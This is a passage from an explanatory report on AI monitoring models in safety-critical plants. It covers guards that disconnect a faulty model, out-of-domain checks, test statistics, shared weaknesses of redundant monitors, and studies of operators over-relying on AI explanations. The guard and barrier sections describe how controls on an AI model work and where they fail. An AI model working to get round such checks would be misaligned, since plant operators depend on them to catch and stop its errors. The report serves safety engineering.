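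1. At 03:10:00, a loose wire makes a bearing in pump A appear to overheat. The model diagnoses a failing bearing and orders a switch to pump B.
2. The guard starts pump B but keeps pump A running.
3. A technician has left pump B's outlet valve closed, so its flow meter stays at zero.
4. At 03:10:20, the guard rejects the order to stop pump A, disconnects the model from the controls and alerts the operator.
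5. The operator finds the closed valve and the loose wire.

The guard kept the water flowing without any information about why the model had diagnosed a bearing fault. If the bearing really had been failing, the guard would have done the same, and pump A might have seized a few minutes later. The engineers had to decide in advance to risk damaging a pump rather than stop the cooling.

This guard also does nothing when the model misses a fault, because the model then gives no order for the guard to check. The plant needs a separate alarm for missed faults, such as one for low flow, but that alarm may sound only after the pump has failed.

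Engineers can make a guard easier to verify by giving the model less freedom, but Adelard notes that this reduces the benefit of using AI. Adelard is also sceptical of guards that monitor the model's own confidence. A model usually learns to estimate its confidence from the same data it learns its task from, so it may be confident in the very cases where it is wrong.

### Recognising unfamiliar readings

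Test results apply only to conditions like those of the tests, so a plant also needs to detect when the readings fall outside the operational domain. The simplest check sets a minimum and a maximum for each reading, but it misses unusual combinations. Suppose two pressure sensors usually rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.95. If x and y are their readings, measured in standard deviations from the average, the distance d from normal is given by:

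d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both sensors read 2 above average, d² is about 4, but if one reads 2 above and the other 2 below, d² is 160, although neither reading is unusual by itself. For readings that follow a normal distribution, only one healthy pair in a thousand has a d² above 13.8, so a limit of 13.8 would accept the first pair and reject the second. Such a check might have flagged the July pump's next failure, in January, because the training records contained few cases of heavy vibration with a cold river.

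But faults also make readings unfamiliar. If the check switched the monitor off whenever two pressures disagreed, it could suppress the alarm during a fault. It would be better to raise an alarm for unfamiliar readings and withhold only the diagnosis. That would not help with a fault that barely changes the readings, such as the heat exchanger leak in the NRC staff's study. No check of the seven readings could have caught that leak reliably.

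Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors at present. A detector learns what is normal from the training data, so a gap in the data can affect both the detector and the model. Adelard suggests that engineers could define a narrower domain that a simple program can check, or change the surroundings, for example by installing lights so a camera never has to work in the dark. A plant could also accept only inputs it has already tested, but it would then lose the model's ability to handle new ones.

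### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If engineers observe no failures in T hours, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely. The limit is:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

The last row of the table uses the limit for catastrophic failures of large aeroplanes.

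| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One system running continuously | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

One failure during the test raises the limit from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the last row would require about 540,000 years of testing. Retraining the model resets the test time to zero.

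The calculation is similar for separate trials, such as attempts to detect a fault. If the chance of a miss is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 27 successes in the NRC staff's pump study, setting this to 0.05 gives the limit on p of about one in ten.

Healthy operation cannot replace these trials, because a year without a fault shows whether the monitor raises false alarms but not how many faults it misses. To show that it misses fewer than one worn bearing in 100, engineers need about 300 worn bearings. If each pump wears out a bearing every ten years, 1,000 pumps would produce that many in three years.

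Simulation is much faster. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of these had ended safely, that would have been evidence that the chance of failure was at most about two in a million per encounter. That bound holds only if the simulator produces each kind of encounter about as often as it occurs in real flights. Katz and colleagues argue that such tests cannot rule out faulty advice in situations that fall between the tested encounters.

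Adelard raises the same problem for AI in general, because a model's output can change abruptly between two tested inputs. In conventional software, engineers can concentrate on boundary values, such as a pressure just above and just below a limit, and assume that the program behaves predictably in between. AI developers also often split one set of records into training and test data, so a fault that appears nowhere in the records won't appear in the tests either.

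### Unforeseen faults and shared causes

Defenders of safeguards reply that no single component has to be so reliable. If the model misses one fault in 100 and an independent low-flow alarm fails one time in 1,000, both will fail together once in 100,000. Testing them together to that standard would take about 300,000 trials, but testing them separately would take roughly 3,300 in total.

The saving disappears if the two parts fail for the same reason. Suppose a plant buys monitors from two suppliers, and each misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same fault 1 percent of the time. But the suppliers may have trained them on similar records that contain few examples of some faults. With invented numbers, the result might be:

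| | Common faults (90% of cases) | Rare faults (10% of cases) | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor misses | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Both monitors miss | 0.01% | 83% | 8.3% |

The second monitor adds very little, and testing the two monitors separately would not reveal this. If the engineers did not think of the rare faults, they would not include them in a joint test either. The 27 successes in the pump study set a limit on the miss rate for the six faults that the NRC staff had simulated, but not for the leak they added later.

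Understanding the models could help here. An engineer who knew that both monitors relied on river temperature would expect both to miss worn bearings in winter, and could add a winter test or a different kind of alarm. Knowing which readings a model does not use would also help the engineer predict which unlisted faults it cannot detect.

Cheaper precautions, such as listing which readings each fault should change and using separate sensors, protect well against a broken sensor but less well against a misleading pattern in the training data. Two networks with separate sensors could both learn to rely on the season, one from the river's temperature and the other from a bearing's temperature, and both could fail in January. Explanations and internal analysis would probably be most useful for finding such shared weaknesses, if the methods were reliable enough.

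### Why an advisory monitor needs less proof

Most monitors do not need to meet a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because they only give advice. Suppose scheduled inspections catch 90 percent of bearing faults in time. A monitor that catches half of the others raises the total to 95 percent, and one that catches none leaves it at 90. As long as people keep doing the inspections as carefully as before, the engineers mainly have to show that the monitor is useful and does not raise too many false alarms. Data from a few dozen faults could be enough to show this.

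An advisory system can end up making decisions without anyone giving it control. In ONR's sandbox, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant considered AI that would sort weld radiographs, which are similar to medical X-rays, into "cleared" and "with unacceptable defect". A qualified radiographer would review every radiograph in the second group but check the cleared ones only periodically, so the AI would effectively make the decision for most of the cleared welds.

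Random checks can limit this risk. If the radiographer examines 300 cleared radiographs chosen at random and finds no defects, the company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the cleared ones show a defect the radiographer would have recognised. Whether 1 percent is acceptable depends on what harm a leaking weld could do and what else would contain the leak.

ONR suggests that operators start with strict controls and remove those that early operation shows to be unnecessary. A plant should be careful about removing inspections, because they are often how people find faults the monitor missed. Without them, the monitor's record might look better only because nobody was finding its mistakes. Continuing to inspect a random tenth of the pumps would preserve some evidence of missed faults.

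### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The main disagreement is over whether understanding a model reveals dangerous failures that good testers would miss. To test this, researchers could build 20 pairs of pump monitors and backup alarms, and give half the pairs a shared weakness. They would ask two teams of engineers to predict when the monitor and alarm in each pair would fail together. Both teams would have the same amount of time, a simulator, and tools for verification and out-of-domain detection, but only one would also have explanation methods and access to the networks' internals.

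The organisers would then run every pair on faults that neither team had seen, which plant staff would choose from reports of real events. They would count each team's correct and false predictions of joint failures. If the team with access to the internals did no better, regulators would have little reason to demand that access where independent safeguards exist. If it found shared weaknesses that the other team missed, a safety case that relied only on tests and barriers would leave out useful evidence.

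Plants could also check whether their barriers are independent by running two monitors alongside their normal inspections, pooling the records and counting how often both monitors missed the same fault. In the example with two suppliers, independent monitors would both miss about one fault in 100, while monitors with the shared weakness would both miss about eight in 100. A few hundred faults should be enough to tell whether the monitors are independent or share that weakness, though plants might need several years to collect them.

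## Whether explanations help operators decide

People who want monitoring models to be understandable assume that explanations lead to better decisions. Researchers have tested this with pilots, air traffic controllers and licensed nuclear crews, but more often with students. Explanations usually help when the model is right, but they can make people more likely to agree with it when it is wrong.

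Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, either by acting on a false alarm or by trusting a false all-clear. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, for example by ignoring a real alarm. A good explanation makes operators more likely to accept correct output and less likely to accept wrong output. An explanation that only makes the model more convincing reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

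### How many alarms are real

Suppose a model makes 100,000 checks on a fleet of pumps, and the pump needs repair in 100 of them. The model detects 99 percent of these faults and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks on healthy pumps. Most engineers would call that a good detector.

| | Pump needs repair | Pump is healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
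| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9 percent, are real, because healthy pumps so greatly outnumber faulty ones. Mechanics who opened the pump after every alarm would find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven. They would probably start to ignore alarms, including some real ones, so a high proportion of false alarms leads to under-reliance.

If the developers cut false alarms to one in 10,000 healthy checks without missing more faults, the model would raise about ten false alarms, and 91 percent of all alarms would be real. Mechanics would then learn that doubting an alarm usually wastes time, which leads to over-reliance. All-clears are even more tempting to trust, since only one in about 99,000 is false in this example. People could stop checking them and not notice if the model began to miss more faults.

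### Pilots and a flawed recommendation

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose another airport when a flight could not reach its destination. Each pilot dealt with three emergencies in a simulated Airbus A320, using one of four versions of a decision tool.

In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, which looked good on weather and runways. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the tool ignored traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it considered only the factors shown in its table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant if he or she chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

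| Version of the tool | What it added to a table of airport data | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three airports, with highlights on criteria that an airport barely met or failed | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | Highlights only, starting in normal flight | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Hints in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between one pilot and six is statistically significant, and its true size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Every AI version had highlights, so the experiment can't show the effect of recommendations without explanations.

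The highlights were meant to make the tool's assessment clear, but they also misled some pilots. They marked in red the slightly wet runways at Berlin and other airports. Pilots judged the water harmless, but several still found the red hard to ignore and looked for airports without it.

After an engine failure, pilots with AI decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those without. When a passenger had a heart attack, recommendations alone brought no clear gain. Pilots who also had the earlier hints decided about 82 seconds sooner than those with only recommendations, but the difference was of borderline significance. In the Hamburg case, where there was no rush, the AI versions saved no significant time.

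### Nuclear crews and air traffic controllers

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides the best evidence from nuclear plants. It describes three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. In the first two, displays showed the activity of local automation, including controllers and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions), and the crews performed better. In the third, a program carried out steps of the operating procedures and dedicated displays showed its activity, but the crews' performance did not improve.

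None of this automation was a large model, but the results suggest that operators may gain more from seeing what one component is doing than from following an agent as it works through a whole task. If so, a short explanation of a single pump alarm would help them more than a running account from an AI agent.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. The display showed either the proposed solution alone or the solution with a heat map of safe and unsafe routes as an explanation.

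Brain recordings indicated a slightly lower workload with the heat map, and both groups reported being more willing to use it. But the controllers did not think it improved their work more than the plain version did. In interviews, the experts preferred the plain version because the heat map could clutter the screen and hide important information. The study did not measure error rates, so it cannot show whether the heat map prevented mistakes.

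### Spacecraft faults and factory inspection

Diagnosing a spacecraft fault is closer to what a monitoring system does. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed spacecraft anomalies with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person worked one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, they performed better, understood the situation better, felt more confident and trusted the agent more. But the agent's accuracy had no significant effect on trust, which is worrying because people who trust an inaccurate agent as much as an accurate one are likely to over-rely on it.

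*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which compared two kinds of explanation. Basic explanations rated each diagnosis in words, while advanced ones gave numerical likelihoods with detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped most in those cases.

The study closest to maintenance work is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which found that people performed better with explained than with unexplained AI in factory quality inspection and radiology. Inspectors and radiologists can check an explanation against the product or X-ray in front of them, but a mechanic cannot quickly check the explanation for an alarm about a bearing inside a closed pump.

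Some experiments that look relevant cannot isolate the effect of an explanation. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), for instance, one group in a simulated chemical control room received both AI suggestions and the root cause of the predicted failure, while the other received neither.

### Why the average can mislead

*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarises Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 experiments. Showing people more about how an automated system worked generally reduced their errors and made them faster, but it may also have led them to over-rely on the system when it was wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in most studies transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad, but in some they simply agreed with the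 advice more often.

Whether greater agreement helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that without an explanation, people accept 80 percent of correct outputs and 30 percent of wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises these figures to 95 and 50 percent. The share of correct decisions would be:

| Situation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that is right 90% of the time | 79% | 90.5% |
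| Pump alarms, of which 9% are real | 71% | 54% |

The explanation helps in the first case and does harm in the second. With these numbers, it improves the average only if the model is right more than 57 percent of the time. An experiment in which the model is usually right could therefore make an explanation look useful even if it would do harm in a plant with many false alarms. A plant's engineers might still accept extra false alarms in exchange for fewer ignored faults, since opening a healthy pump usually costs less than losing a faulty one. To decide, they need separate acceptance rates for true and false alarms.

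People trained in a subject can still trust wrong AI outputs that come with explanations. For *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88 percent considered it important that AI explain a diagnosis. Across the kinds of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. That figure does not show how many would have trusted the same diagnoses without an explanation.

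### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a chart of important readings into fluent sentences, as Idaho's VIPER program does. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested such text with seven kinds of chart. On a five-point scale, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. People with less experience of AI explanations gained more. Both scores measure how people felt, and a fluent but false explanation could produce the same gains.

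In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions with an AI's help. With explanations from a language model, lay people became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced physicians were much harder to mislead. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu concludes that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

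In a plant, this would make new mechanics the most likely to be misled by a well-written but wrong diagnosis. Experience may help less when the fault is rare, because even an expert may never have seen it.

The format of an explanation can also affect people's impressions more than their decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, people made medical diagnoses with a conversational AI that presented its reasons in four formats. Decision trees took the least mental effort and flowcharts the most. The format also affected trust but had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy.

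### Time pressure

People under pressure may not read an explanation. The experts in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* considered explanations useful, mostly in retrospect, but seldom asked for one during the task because they felt short of time. They were most likely to ask when the AI's answer differed from their own first decision. An explanation can then help settle which of the two is wrong. But if a person and a model make the same mistake, their answers match, so the person has less reason to ask.

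In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), seafarers found an AI assistant's output easy to understand but said it was unlikely to change their decisions. This could be sound judgement or under-reliance, depending on how often the assistant was right and they were wrong.

The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports that showing several types of explanation together increased mental load in some studies. Another review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reports that explanations work better when something specific triggers them, such as low confidence or a high-risk action. These findings suggest giving control-room operators a one-line reason with each alarm and further detail on request.

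### Loss of skill

Operators can reject a wrong explanation only if they know enough to doubt it, and they may lose that knowledge if a model makes most of the diagnoses. Controllers in the heat-map study raised this worry. Cartocci and colleagues also report that controllers sometimes began to doubt a solution they had already found when the AI proposed a different one, and that students did so more than experts.

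There is little good evidence on how quickly plant operators lose their skills. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* studied 204 university students taking back control in an air traffic simulation, but they had no long-practised skill to lose. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews and did not find the commonly predicted trade-off, in which more automation improves routine work but makes people perform worse when it fails. Their result is a reason not to assume this trade-off, although a simulator experiment cannot show what happens after ten years of relying on a model.

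Explanations might preserve skill if people learn from them. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* suggests that showing how automation reaches its advice could help people learn the task. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations aimed at the mistakes people were likely to make. In that study, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. A plant that wants to know whether its mechanics can still diagnose a pump should therefore give them some cases without the model, rather than rely on the mechanics' own opinion of their skill.

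### Designs meant to prevent over-reliance

One remedy is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the model's. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier studies found this effective, but that people disliked it and got no help while deciding. Some pilots in their own study proposed the same idea. One compared it to a captain who hears the first officer's view before naming a preferred airport, so that each can catch the other's mistakes. The method would suit a maintenance engineer who has days to decide better than an operator who has only seconds.

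Evidence is mixed on whether showing operators the model's confidence helps them. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which it improved people's reliance on AI. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that in a task managing uncrewed vehicles, information about the system's reasoning helped, while information about its confidence did not. Showing confidence can also mislead operators if the model is badly calibrated.

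A third design gives people information before they need to decide. Pilots who had seen hints during normal flight often had a plan ready for the medical emergency and used the recommendation to confirm it. Similarly, a control-room display could show a pump's slowly rising temperature for days before any alarm, so the operator would already have an opinion when the model offered a diagnosis.

Operators may also need to know what a model leaves out. Seventeen of the 32 pilots wondered what the tool took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included reserves, while only three asked why it had made a recommendation. A pump alarm could include a note that the model has no reading from the heat exchanger. Such a note is easier to get right than an account of the network's reasoning. But the pilots already knew that the tool used only the data in its table, and most of those given recommendations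 still overlooked the traffic, so a general warning is not enough and the display would have to name the missing factor when it matters.

### What specialists have told regulators

Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), spoke at the NRC's AI workshop on 24 September 2025. According to Endsley's slide, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, people cannot make up for an AI's limits if they are no longer actively involved in the task. The slide also includes a warning that AI can bias its users' attention and decisions, which fits the pilots' response to the red highlights.

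Endsley recommended four safeguards: real-time transparency, measures to expose and avoid bias, a safe state to fall back on, and tests of the person and the AI together. The experiments most clearly support joint testing. A test of the diversion tool alone would have shown that it found airports reasonably well but left out one factor, and only a test with pilots could show how often they would overlook that factor too.

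Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, are more cautious about transparency. They reviewed tests of the most prominent framework for designing it and found weak or inconsistent effects on workload and situation awareness. But they also warn against hiding automation, citing the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers deliberately kept an automatic flight-control function in the background before two fatal crashes.

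Kraev (2024), in *Nuclear Regulators Call For 'Right Balance Of Trust' With Human Operators*, reports that the British, American and Canadian regulators consider this balance essential to using AI in nuclear plants. They have not said how to measure it. A practical start would be to measure how often operators accept correct alarms and how often they accept false ones.

### Which explanations have support

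| Task | Explanation with some support | Who took part | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising local plant automation | Displays of what each component's automation is doing | Licensed nuclear crews | No benefit found for procedure automation |
| Diagnosing spacecraft faults | Numerical likelihoods with detailed reasons, especially under uncertainty | Laboratory participants | Effect of wrong diagnoses not separated |
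| Inspecting products and medical images | Explanations people can check against the item or image | Factory and radiology study | Physicians in another study trusted false diagnoses |
| Keeping aircraft apart | Heat maps, mainly for training and planning | Experienced and student controllers | No error rates |
| Choosing a diversion airport | Hints in normal flight, then recommendations | Airline pilots | Small groups, and some hints misled |

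Neither these experiments nor the VIPER trials gave maintenance engineers both real and false alarms from a plant monitor, with and without explanations.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from students and other lay people. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that experts probably differ from them in skill and motivation, and often supervise automation instead of judging one piece of advice at a time. Experts probably also tend to agree with a convincing mistake, since some pilots and physicians did. A plant would have to measure the size of this effect with its own staff and a realistic share of false alarms, because the size found in lay people does not carry over to experts.
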